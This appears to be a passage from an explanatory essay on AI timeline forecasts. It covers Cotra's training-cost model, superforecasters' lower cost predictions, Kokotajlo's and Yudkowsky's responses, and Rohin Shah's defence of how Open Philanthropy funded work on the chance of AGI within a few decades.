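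On the other hand, most of the outside world expected even slower progress. In 2022 a group of superforecasters predicted that the most expensive AI training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that it would cost $1 billion in 2025. Owen Cotton-Barratt saw her report and Carlsmith's as honest attempts to put reasoning in public where others could criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo did so with Cotra's. He changed her inputs to values he found more realistic, got a median of around 2030, and said that working with the model had shifted his intuitions. Yudkowsky accepted that Cotra and Carlsmith were earnest, but thought they hadn't realised how hard it is to keep the preferences of funders and friends out of a forecast.

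Shah's broader defence is that Open Philanthropy had to do something with its money, and keeping it would also have been a choice. He thinks a funder should first look for actions that are good on any timeline. Where too much value depends on the date, it should use its best estimate, even a poor one, while avoiding anything that would do serious harm if the estimate were wrong. Another commenter objected that a very doubtful model should barely change anyone's beliefs, since people can invent equally doubtful models for any date. Shah thought Cotra's model was better than that, and more informative than asking people for their intuitions. He added that Open Philanthropy saw a meaningful chance of AGI within 20 years when most people thought it was far away, and that its decision to put a lot of effort into that possibility now looks excellent.

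His defence is strongest for technical research, which he knew from working at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded. He didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had turned down people who wanted to warn the public about short timelines, though he didn't remember many such projects being ready for funding in 2020. A forecast that put AGI too far away could have done the most damage to this kind of work, because a public warning campaign is much easier to postpone if AGI seems 30 years away. The rejected applications from those years, with the staff's reasons at the time, would be better evidence than anyone's memory of what Open Philanthropy believed.
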